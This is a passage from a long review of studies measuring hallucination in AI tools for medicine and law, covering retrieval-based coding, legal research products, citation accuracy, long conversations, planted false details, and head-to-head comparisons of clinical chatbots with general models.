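|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14% → 0% | 72% → 16% | 45% → 23% |
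| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% → 0.003% | 68% → 20% | 55% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% → 0.003% | 72% → 20% | 32% → 25% |

With retrieval, about four in five codes were real but wrong by this measure. A likely reason is that the search often failed to include the right concept in its five results. Without retrieval, many of the invented codes came from abbreviations for blood tests, such as MCV, which look nothing like the official names.

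A real but wrong code can be harder to catch than an invented one. The last digit of every SNOMED CT code is a check digit calculated from the others, and in most versions of the task more than 99% of the invented codes had the wrong check digit. A short program would have caught these without retrieval. A real code passes that test even when it is wrong for the patient, and only someone who compares it with the patient's record will notice the error.

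Born and colleagues work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing coding system, and they used its software to produce many of the reference answers. They acknowledge that this favors their system in the accuracy scores. This bias does not affect the count of invented codes, which depends only on the published list, and it is unlikely to explain why the same model scored worse with retrieval. Retrieval did raise the overlap between the text that the model marked and the correct text, averaged over codes, from 9% to 15% for Claude Opus 4.6. That average weights each code equally, so the many invented codes probably lowered the score without retrieval.

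### When retrieval did not help

Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, found no overall benefit from retrieval. They gave models passages from the American Heart Association's 2021 guideline and asked 28 true-or-false questions, five times each, about which dental patients should take antibiotics to prevent endocarditis, a life-threatening heart infection. They then compared three models' scores with the same models' scores without retrieval in the team's earlier study.

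GPT-4o scored 78.6% both with and without the guideline, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse with it. When the prompt began by telling the model it was an experienced dentist, GPT-4o and Gemini did slightly better with retrieval and only Claude did worse. None of these differences was statistically significant. The test had 28 questions, each worth 3.6 percentage points, so it could easily miss a moderate benefit or harm.

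The scoring also put closed designs at a disadvantage. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues marked uncertain answers and refusals as incorrect, so a model that declined because the search had returned the wrong passage scored no better than one that gave dangerous advice. Another model in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 42% with retrieval, below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that many of its errors were refusals or hedged answers. The study is therefore weak evidence about hallucination, and accuracy could have fallen even if safety improved.

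Still, retrieval can be expected to fail sometimes, partly because the 2021 guideline gives its antibiotic regimens and the conditions that call for them mainly in tables, which software often converts badly. Rewthamrongsris's team also suggest that large models had already learned this widely published guideline, so imperfect passages could only make their answers worse. They cite a study in which adding text from a standard medical textbook changed models' accuracy by between −10.3% and +1.9%.

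Mourão and Juliasse (2026), in the letter *Re: Evaluating RAG-LLMs for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, replied that such results should be attributed to the whole system, including the prompt, the search settings and the model, and not to retrieval alone. They also objected to accuracy as a measure of safety because it counts all wrong answers equally. Withholding antibiotics from a patient with an artificial heart valve could be fatal, while giving them to a low-risk patient usually does much less harm.

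### Small samples, chosen questions and older models

These comparisons show that a source can sharply reduce hallucination when it contains the answer and the search finds it. The effect appeared in two languages besides English, in several fields of medicine and in models from different developers. Its size in ordinary use is much less certain.

Some of the samples are very small. Finding 0 hallucinations in 22 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, and 0 in 100 with a rate of up to about 3%, by the calculation used earlier for validating a medical tool. If a hospital's doctors asked 1,000 questions a week, a 3% rate would mean about 30 hallucinations a week.

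The choice of questions probably matters more than their number. Most teams wrote their questions from the document they then gave the model, so the document nearly always contained the answer. Real users don't know what is in the source. Of the teams that tested chatbots on medical questions, only Nishisako's deliberately asked about topics outside the source, and only that team reported how often each version declined to answer. For the others, we can't tell whether a low hallucination rate came with fewer useful answers.

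Overlap between the test and the source can also inflate results. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, measured this while testing whether models could tell from a description of a seizure where in the brain it began. Their software retrieved similar past cases as examples. A simple program that used no language model and relied on the most similar case scored 55.7 out of 100. Its score fell to 50.4 when the team prevented the test cases and stored cases from sharing identical descriptions, and to 49.0 when they kept all cases from the same publication together in either the test set or the stored set. Retrieval combined with shuffling the order of the possible answers clearly improved the results of four of the seven language models.

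The cancer study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the contrast study used small models from 2024, and even the models in the 2026 studies now have successors. Newer models could change the results in either direction. They may reproduce more guidelines correctly without a source, so Vollmer and colleagues expect the gain in accuracy from adding one to shrink, though a source would still let doctors trace each recommendation. Newer models may also follow instructions to use only the supplied text more reliably, which would make closed systems safer.

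These studies differ too much in their definitions, models and settings for an average to be useful. The rates without a source range from 8% in the contrast study to 42% in the mouth cancer study, but the 8% counts errors that one radiologist judged could change a patient's care, while the 42% counts any contradiction or invented detail that an automated judge flagged. The scoping review *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (2026) did not pool its 21 sources for the same reason. Only five of them were empirical studies or model evaluations.

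## Tests built to make closed systems fail

Most of the controlled comparisons gave a model questions that its source could answer. Other researchers have made the tests harder by using long conversations, questions that rest on a mistake, and patient records that contain an error. Their results show which failures can remain in a closed system. The fullest audit of commercial products comes from law.

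### Legal tools sold as free of hallucination

In 2023 and 2024, companies that sell legal databases presented closed systems as the remedy for invented cases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext said its controls required its assistant to answer from reliable data "or not to answer at all". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which had bought Casetext, said that retrieval in its Westlaw research tool "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". None of them had offered clear evidence, according to Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*

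The team tested three products in spring 2024. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research each searched a large collection of court decisions and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searched only guidance written by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, GPT-4 answered the same questions without searching any documents.

The team publicly registered its 202 questions before the test so that it could not pick the ones the products got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice materials. The answers to another 70 depended on place or time, for example because courts disagree or a later case changed the rule. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 had a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach someone's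 solar panels.

Magesh and his coauthors graded every response by hand. A single false statement made a response incorrect, and incorrect responses counted as hallucinations. So did correct responses whose citations did not support their main points. Responses that declined to answer or gave no citations for their main points counted as incomplete. Only correct responses with sound citations counted as accurate. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, agreed with 85% of them in a sample of 48.

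This standard is stricter than requiring the response to match the retrieved text. If the software retrieved an overruled case and the model summarized it accurately, the response still counted as a hallucination, because a lawyer needs to know current law.

The last column of the table leaves out incomplete responses.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucination | Hallucinations among complete answers |
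|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI hallucinated on the same share of questions, but Ask Practical Law AI's rate was that low because it left most questions without a complete answer. Many of these gaps are due to its small corpus. Almost half of the complete answers it did give were wrong or misgrounded. Westlaw's high rate may partly reflect the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, since longer answers have more room for errors.

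All three products hallucinated on a smaller share of the questions asked than GPT-4 did. But when they gave an answer, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4, so much of their advantage came from answering fewer questions. The comparison is also not a controlled test of retrieval, because the products had their own instructions and the team instructed GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which discouraged it from abstaining.

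### Where the legal tools went wrong

Each product listed the documents it had retrieved, so the team could compare those documents with the answer and judge the likely cause of each hallucination. Some hallucinations had several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Likely cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
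| The source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A better search would therefore help Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, where the search often found useful documents but the model misread them. Westlaw's tool wrote that the Supreme Court had established a rule about collateral in *Robers v. United States*, which held the opposite. In another answer, it presented one party's statement as the court's ruling. It also reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do.

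Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land and cited a real case, *Byrd v. State*, though the court in that case had struck the law down. Sources that do not apply are a familiar hazard in medicine too, where a passage may be accurate but out of date or written for different patients.

Westlaw marks cases that are no longer good law with a red flag, and its AI tool sometimes stated a rule from such a case without citing it. Magesh's team suspects that the software added citations after the model had written its answer, and left out those to flagged cases. If so, this safeguard made errors harder to check, because it removed citations from the statements most likely to be false.

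The false-premise questions caused less trouble than expected. Accuracy was higher on them than on any other type, although for these questions the graders also accepted a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources. Still, when the team asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it named a real case that a different judge had decided. The plaintiff in that case was called William Luther, so the search had probably matched the names.

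### What the companies promised afterward

After the test, LexisNexis released a second generation of its product and said it promised "not perfection", only that all linked citations were free of hallucination. In practice, this means each link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could meet this standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question. They also mention a 2024 report of Lexis+ AI citing cases dated 2025, which would break even that promise.

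Thomson Reuters refused the team access to Westlaw's tool three times, then granted it after the first results came out. Its executives had used "hallucination" once to mean invented cases and statutes and once to mean any plausible but completely false response. A rate close to zero is far easier to reach under the first definition.

These figures describe products from spring 2024, so they don't establish the error rates of legal tools in late 2026. Westlaw's tool appeared to run on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. A new test would need new questions, because a company can correct the published mistakes without fixing what caused them. For this reason, the team kept a random half of its questions and answers private.

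### Real articles that do not support the claim

Jin and colleagues used Med-V1, their small model for checking claims against articles, to separate invented citations from citations of real articles that don't support the claim. They had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions and cite references in one of seven formats: five common reference styles, a PubMed number alone, or a DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) alone. Software searched PubMed for each cited article, and Med-V1 judged whether the articles found there supported the claims.

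| Required citation | Matched a PubMed article | Matched but unsupported, GPT-4o | Matched but unsupported, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reference styles | 45–83% | 43–56% | 45–53% |
| PubMed number | 100% | 96% | 86% |
| DOI | Few | Over 80% | 48% |

A PubMed number that leads to a real article is weak evidence that the citation is sound, because PubMed numbers its articles in sequence and almost any plausible number belongs to one. Every number the models gave led to a real article, but nearly all of those articles failed to support the claim. GPT-5, for example, gave the number of an article on imaging in keyhole surgery as its source for a statement about skin moisturizers.

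GPT-5 was about as unreliable as GPT-4o in the five ordinary styles, but its answers contained 19 to 36 cited claims on average, compared with 5 to 7 for GPT-4o and about 10 for human experts. A reader would therefore have many more unsupported claims to find.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Med-V1 used only titles and abstracts, so it could miss support elsewhere in an article. It also agreed with human labels on only about 75% of claims from this collection. Some citations that did not match may have been real, since the share that matched depended heavily on the reference style.

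These models also cited from memory, so the results apply to open-ended generation. A closed system that cites passages it has just retrieved should do better, but the legal audit shows that misgrounding can still occur. A clinician may also trust a misgrounded statement more because it cites a real guideline.

### The same question after a long conversation

Magesh's team opened a new conversation for each question, as testers usually do. Clinicians may ask several questions in one conversation, and a retrieval system may use the earlier ones when it searches. *RAG in clinical practice* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the answers.

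A team at Asan Medical Center in Seoul gave GPT-5 mini a single source, the 2024 European guideline on chronic coronary disease. For each question, the software retrieved the five closest passages. In the test question, a patient who had bypass surgery after a heart attack asked which drug to take for life to prevent clots, how strongly the guideline recommends it, and when doctors might add a second drug.

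The researchers asked this question 100 times in a new conversation and 100 times after each of several conversation histories of different lengths. The histories came from 50 related questions that another model had written and the system had answered. GPT-5 judged whether the retrieved passages supported each answer. It found hallucinations in 5 of the 100 answers with no history and in 40 of 100 after ten earlier exchanges. With 20 to 50 exchanges, the rate stayed between 37% and 44%.

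Jung and his coauthors mainly blame the search. With no conversation history, the search found the line recommending lifelong aspirin after bypass surgery. After ten exchanges, it returned passages about patients who had received stents and also needed anticoagulants, a different group of drugs from aspirin.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the new question's embedding is (1, 0), the bypass passage's is (0.96, 0.28) and the stent passage's is (0.6, 0.8). The question's similarity is 0.96 to the bypass passage and 0.6 to the stent passage, so the bypass passage ranks first. If the software adds earlier exchanges about stents to the search text, the combined embedding might move to (0.6, 0.8). The similarities then become 0.80 and 1.00, so the stent passage ranks first even though the question has not changed.

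The team printed one faulty answer. Its advice to take aspirin for life was correct, but the model added that the guideline gives a second drug after bypass surgery a grade of "Class IIb, Level B". That grade appears in one of the retrieved passages, in a recommendation for patients with an irregular heartbeat. The model may have moved it from one treatment to the other.

The jump from 5% to 40% is much too large to be due to chance, but it concerns one question, one simulated conversation and one system. It could also be exaggerated, because GPT-5 checked each answer against only the passages retrieved for that answer, not the whole guideline. If the model repeated something true that it had found earlier in the conversation, GPT-5 could still mark it as a hallucination. In the printed example, GPT-5 found only that the passages did not state the grade, which is a weaker finding than the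 "incorrect" grade the paper describes.

The researchers recommend searching with only the latest question. That would have worked here because the test question was complete in itself, but it would fail with a follow-up such as "And if she is over 75?", which makes no sense without the conversation. A designer could have the model rewrite the follow-up as a full question before the search, though the rewriting could introduce errors. The researchers also suggest checking each answer against the guideline and checking doses and grades against a database, but they did not test any of these remedies.

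### One invented detail in a patient's case

The tests described so far used questions that were sound or had a fairly visible mistake. In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) hid the mistake inside a patient's case. They wrote 300 short cases, each with one invented test, sign or disease, and had physicians review them. The inventions included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*.

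Six models produced 5,400 responses under three settings. The researchers counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. For example, one model described the nonexistent "Helkand Disease" as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhea and poor absorption of food. Under standard settings, the models hallucinated in 66% of responses on average. Making them always choose the most likely next token did not significantly reduce that rate.

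A warning in the prompt helped more. The warning was a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. It lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six models, fell from 53% to 23%.

In a follow-up, *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, more often than GPT-4o had. With a warning, the rate fell to under 8%. GPT-5 could evidently avoid most of these errors but did not do so by default. A product built on it could therefore behave very differently depending on whether its hidden instructions include a one-line warning.

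These rates are little help in judging whether the warning also makes a model reject real findings. A model that doubted everything would score perfectly, so a full test would include cases with real but unusual findings and count how often the model rejected them.

GPT-4o elaborated on more than half of these invented details, although the closely related GPT-4 handled the false premises in the legal audit fairly well. The difference may lie in where the mistake appeared. A request for a case on stolen sunlight has the mistake at its center, while a made-up blood test in a list of results is a side detail in a question about the patient.

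The models in these experiments had no medical library to consult. A closed system could look up each test and disease in a fixed vocabulary and flag any name that was missing. This would catch "serum neurostatin", much as a search for the text of "Varghese" should have alerted the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*. The lookup would need an exact match, because a search for similar passages would probably return something about real blood tests. Even an exact lookup would miss a false statement that used only real terms.

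### When the source is wrong

Omar and several of the same colleagues published a larger study of such false statements in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They took real hospital discharge notes and added one piece of false advice to each. In one note, for a patient with bleeding from an inflamed esophagus, the false advice was to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. They also used the 300 invented cases and health myths from the discussion site Reddit.

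According to Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements*, the study covered 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, although Mount Sinai's announcement gave nine models and more than a million prompts. With neutral wording, the models accepted 46.1% of the false statements in discharge notes but only 8.9% of those from Reddit. Among the models that gave usable answers, GPT-4o did best, accepting 10.6% of false statements overall. Some models accepted more than 60%, and several trained specially for medicine did worse than general models. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none, but only because it refused almost every request.

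Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concluded that a claim's wording influences the models more than its accuracy does. The gap between notes and Reddit posts is weak evidence for this, because the two groups contained different claims. Common myths have been debunked many times online, so models may have recognized them from training. The team's tests of different wordings for the same claim are better evidence. Models accepted a claim more often when the text added that a senior clinician had confirmed it. Adding that many people believed the claim lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points, perhaps because that phrase often comes before a correction.

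The discharge notes are the most important part of the study for closed systems. A tool that summarizes charts faithfully will repeat the cold milk advice, which is not an error by the closed-domain standard. If 2% of charts contained a false recommendation and the tool copied every one, 2% of its summaries would contain false advice, but its measured hallucination rate would be zero.

Better grounding cannot solve this, because the tool is already working as designed. Leaving out the cold milk without saying so would also be unsafe, because the next doctor needs to know what the hospital told the patient, and a tool that dropped advice it rated doubtful would sometimes drop correct advice. A safer summary would report the recommendation and flag it as doubtful. That requires a source besides the chart, such as a collection of guidelines, which adds a second search and a second comparison,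 each with its own errors. The checker built by Masimov's team shows the likely problem, since 39% of its flags were on claims that agreed with the guideline.

Published guidelines also contain errors. Jin and colleagues ran Med-V1 on about 57,000 statements from guideline articles published between 2015 and 2025, each with a single citation. It flagged about 2,700 as contradicting the article they cited. Two reviewers examined 100 of the flagged statements and confirmed 32. One of these attributed better physical function 12 weeks after knee replacement to exercise before surgery, but the cited trial found no lasting benefit over that period.

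If that sample is typical, about 860 of the 57,000 statements, or 1.5%, cite an article that contradicts them. The number could be higher, because the reviewers did not check statements that Med-V1 had passed. The medical advice in these statements may still be correct, since other research may support it. But 17 of the 32 confirmed cases concerned whether a treatment works, and a system that quotes guidelines word for word would reproduce them all.

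### Why these are not rates for ordinary use

None of these percentages estimates how often a doctor or lawyer would meet a hallucination on a normal day. That also depends on how often the difficult condition arises:

overall rate = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *s*

Here *p* is the share of requests that contain the difficulty, *r* is the hallucination rate on those requests, and *s* is the rate on all others. With *r* at 66%, the average for invented details, and *s* assumed to be 2%, the overall rate would be 2.6% if 1 request in 100 contained such a detail and 8.4% if 1 in 10 did. The planted-detail experiments measure *r* by setting *p* to 100%, so they do not estimate *p*.

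*p* is probably small for invented diseases. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classes the 300-case experiment as unlike real use because the false details were deliberate. Accidental errors in charts are a more realistic danger, as when someone copies an old medication list into a new note. Ten earlier exchanges are not unusual, but the Asan result is limited because it rests on one question.

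The legal questions fall in between. Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions because lawyers most need to research those, and they state that their results do not estimate the hallucination rate across all legal queries. The results do refute a claim that hallucination has been eliminated, since a few clear counterexamples are enough for that. Estimating the rate in daily work would require knowing what lawyers actually ask. Only the companies can see this in their records, and Magesh and colleagues urge them to disclose it.

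## General models compared with closed clinical tools

A doctor can ask a clinical question of a general chatbot or of a product for clinicians that draws on medical literature. Researchers have compared the two several times since late 2025, with opposite results. Most of these comparisons measured the overall quality of the answers, and few counted hallucinations.

### Medical training does not close a model

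Some developers adapt a model to medicine by training it further on medical text. The model may learn more medicine this way, but it still answers from its parameters, so its generation stays open-ended. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and their coauthors compared four such medical models with seven general ones on seven tasks. A median of 76.6% of the general models' responses were free of hallucination, compared with 51.3% for the medical models. The general model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings.

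This doesn't show that medical training does harm. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, scored between 28.6% and 61.9%, while Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.6%, but MedGemma is also much smaller. To isolate the effect of medical training, researchers would have to compare each medical model with the general model it was built on.

Asking models to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucination in 86.4% of comparisons and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 87.6% to over 97%. Physicians who examined the remaining hallucinations traced 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than to missing knowledge. A closed source can supply missing facts, but it does less to correct faulty reasoning about facts the model already has.

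*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) reports the opposite on both questions. An automatic detector found hallucinations in 68.7% of responses from models that write out their reasoning and in 64.7% of responses from models that don't. Medically tuned models hallucinated slightly less often than general ones (64% against 67%). The gaps are small, and the test was designed to provoke errors. The paper also compared different models, whereas Kim and his coauthors gave the same model two different prompts, which is the better test of the effect of reasoning.

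### Invented references in 2026

Fabricated references, which alarmed doctors in 2023, still appear in open-ended generation. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields, including biomedical research, and looked up all 69,557 in three scholarly databases. The models had no search tool. The share the databases could not confirm ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

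Newer models were not always better. The share of references that were unconfirmed fell from 45.3% with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% with Anthropic's Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% with its newer small model. Part of OpenAI's improvement came from GPT-5-mini giving fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini for the same prompts. Confirmed references fell by about a quarter, from 4,282 to 3,149, while unconfirmed ones fell from 3,542 to 406.

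The rates are somewhat too high, because Naser counted a reference as real only if it closely matched a database record. An automated web check found that 71 of 75 near matches were genuine, as were 8 of 75 references with no good match. Every model did worse when asked for "recent" references than for "seminal" ones, but how much worse is unclear. Naser gives rates of 74.1% for recent references and 55.0% for seminal ones, but the overall rate was only 42%, so these figures can't describe the same set of references.

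Most of the ten models were small and cheap, and none gave formal references unless the prompt asked for them. The audit is therefore weak evidence about a leading chatbot that searches the web before it cites. Searching doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. When OpenAI checked real conversations with browsing enabled, about one in eight claims by o3, now an old model, was wrong.

### Harmful advice with nothing invented

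*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that measures potential harm, though people sometimes cite it in arguments about hallucination. Its 100 cases are anonymized versions of real messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford asked specialists for advice. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. A system commits an error of omission if it fails to recommend an action rated 7 or more, and an error of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or less.

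In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose and referring her to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead slowly, with protective drugs and close monitoring. Gemini's plan could be dangerous, even though it included no invented drugs or precautions. Wu's team did not grade citations, so a system that supported the right plan with an invented trial would lose no points.

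The tested systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. A hypothetical doctor who did nothing would have made them in 37%. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which hallucination counts leave out. The automated grader often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it.

Four widely used clinical tools with retrieval had the lowest error rates, with no significant difference among them, and as a group they outscored the four best general models. They were also more robust when the team changed irrelevant details of a case. A prompt asking for complete recommendations improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse, probably because the companies had already written careful instructions into their products. Some of the clinical tools' advantage may come from those instructions, so the results are evidence for the products but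 only indirectly for their closed sources.

Wu and colleagues also had 101 physicians work through cases with and without AI, which is close to the comparison that the 2023 debate lacked. The physicians' plans scored higher when they had access to GPT-5.4 than when they had only conventional resources. The scores again measure the plans' safety and completeness, not the number of hallucinations in them.

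### The tool "that cannot hallucinate"

The best-known closed product for doctors is OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers clinical questions with references and is free for US clinicians. The company says that more than 40% of US physicians were using it daily by early 2026 and that it handled about 18 million consultations in December 2025 (Fierce Healthcare, *JPM26*, 2026).

OpenEvidence's sources were central to its appeal. Healthcare Brew's *OpenEvidence offers ‘ChatGPT for doctors’ and learns only from verified medical journals* (2025) emphasizes them in its title. The Australian medical news site AusDoc carried a stronger claim in the headline of *JAMA and NEJM back $1.5 billion AI ‘that cannot hallucinate’*, which reported the company's deals with two leading journal groups.

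Even with well-chosen journals, OpenEvidence can fail in the same ways as other retrieval systems, because it accepts free-text questions and a model writes the answers. Sequoia Capital's *The AI Product Going Viral With Doctors* attributes the product's success partly to training smaller, specialized models on peer-reviewed work. But training on scientific articles did not stop Galactica from inventing papers. If OpenEvidence fabricates less, that is probably because it retrieves and cites articles.

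In September 2026, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reported errors in OpenEvidence's answers about medications, including a dangerously high dose and misread research (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool*, 2026). These cases refute the claim that the tool "cannot hallucinate" but don't show how often such errors happen. The links to sources help only if doctors follow them, and most of the doctors NBC interviewed said they did so only after an unexpected result (Gizmodo, *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot*). They would probably miss a misread trial that agreed with what they already believed.

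### General models ahead

In December 2025 a team at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, challenged the assumption that clinical tools were more reliable than general models. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the chatbot version of a reference work for clinicians, with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams, and 500 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's published collection of health conversations with criteria for grading the replies.

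GPT-5 answered 96.2% of the exam questions correctly, and OpenEvidence answered 89.6%. The gap was much wider on HealthBench, where GPT-5 scored 97.0% and OpenEvidence 74.3%. Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues (2026) give these figures in *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, and they later ran their own comparison.

*Nature Medicine*'s *Peer Review File* (2026) records the reviewers' objections to the paper. One was that OpenAI had created HealthBench, and that an OpenAI model had graded the answers and an OpenAI model had scored highest. Both sets of questions were public, so the general models might have been trained on them. The team had also queried the general models through their programming interfaces but entered questions by hand on the clinical tools' websites, where hidden instructions and length limits could have changed the answers. Another reviewer pointed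 out that a specialized tool had narrowly beaten the best general model on NOHARM.

Vishwanath's team responded with newer models, three AI graders from different companies, and a new test. The test used 100 questions that clinicians had asked a private version of GPT at NYU Langone during routine care. Three of 12 physicians rated each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written it.

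| System | Average rating (1–4) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All 12 physicians ranked the three general models above the two clinical tools. The groups' ratings differ by about a third of a point, and part of that gap concerns style. OpenEvidence averaged only 2.84 for clarity, but about 3.37 on the other three qualities if the overall rating is a plain average of all four. Google AI Overview, which summarizes web search results, did about as well as the clinical tools, so access to sources was evidently not enough to earn a high rating.

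One reviewer was still concerned after the revision that the AI graders included models under test, and wanted the physicians' ratings to be the main evidence. That is a sensible way to read the paper. The 100 queries had never been public, so the most serious objections to the exam questions and HealthBench do not apply to them.

### The companies' replies

The paper came out on June 12, 2026. OpenEvidence, by then valued at $17 billion according to AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’*, attacked it on social media and wrote to the journal's editors to demand a retraction and an apology. Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that the company alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest". It claimed that the researchers had asked for access to its programming interface to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after OpenEvidence refused. Nadler also complained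 that the general models had probably seen the test questions.

Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests as the rules required. If the allegation about motive were true, it would be a reason to check more closely how the team chose the questions and collected the answers. But it would not explain why 12 physicians who didn't know which system they were rating all preferred the same group of systems.

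UpToDate objected more specifically that the sample was small, that nobody could reproduce the study, and that it had no rigorous clinical standard for a right answer. The team had released its grading guide and some sample questions, but not the full set. Keeping questions private protects a test from contamination but also prevents outsiders from checking it. In the legal audit, Magesh's team compromised by publishing half of its questions.

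Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the paper, told Spichak that general models would have an advantage in such ratings because they are more fluent and conversational. But she and Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a Boston research center, found the real queries the most compelling part of the paper.

Clinical AI companies also use academic results against each other, according to an article in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *DAILY NEWS CLIP* (2026), in which Nadler described the tension as "between academia and doctors". In September 2026 OpenEvidence announced that its new Darwin model had earned the first perfect score on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*), three months after the company had objected to the same exam questions. It also released three new models for clinicians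 that September, so earlier comparisons describe older versions.

### OpenEvidence ahead

Within weeks of the *Nature Medicine* paper, another team reported the opposite result. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. They compared OpenEvidence's answers with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search on. Doctors saw two unlabeled answers to a question in their own specialty and, on each of five qualities, chose the better one or called them about equal.

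The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. A win difference of zero means the system won as often as it lost.

| System | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness | Quality of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 | +38.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 |

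A win difference can make a modest preference look large. When doctors compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 for accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 15% of the time, and saw little difference in the remaining 40%. Answer length also affected the ratings. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and its accuracy disadvantage disappeared when its answer was the longer one. OpenEvidence stayed ahead whether its answers were longer or shorter.

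OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the doctors. None of the researchers worked for the company, and Jean Feng analyzed the results without knowing which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 149 (1.2%) completed the survey, so the responses may not represent the views of the rest. Respondents with OpenEvidence accounts favored its accuracy by 33.8 points, and those without accounts by 22.6, so familiarity may have added to its lead but can't explain all of it.

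### Why the two studies disagree

Each team drew its real questions from users of the kind of product that did better in its test. The NYU clinicians had chosen to ask a version of GPT, and Feng's physicians had chosen to ask OpenEvidence. Doctors may take different problems to each product. A company also tunes its product on the questions its users ask, so Feng's test may have suited OpenEvidence especially well.

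But the choice of questions can't fully explain the disagreement, because both teams also used HealthBench questions and still got different results. GPT-5 easily beat OpenEvidence when an AI model graded the answers against OpenAI's criteria. When specialists compared answers for Feng's team, OpenEvidence won on accuracy by 14.1 points.

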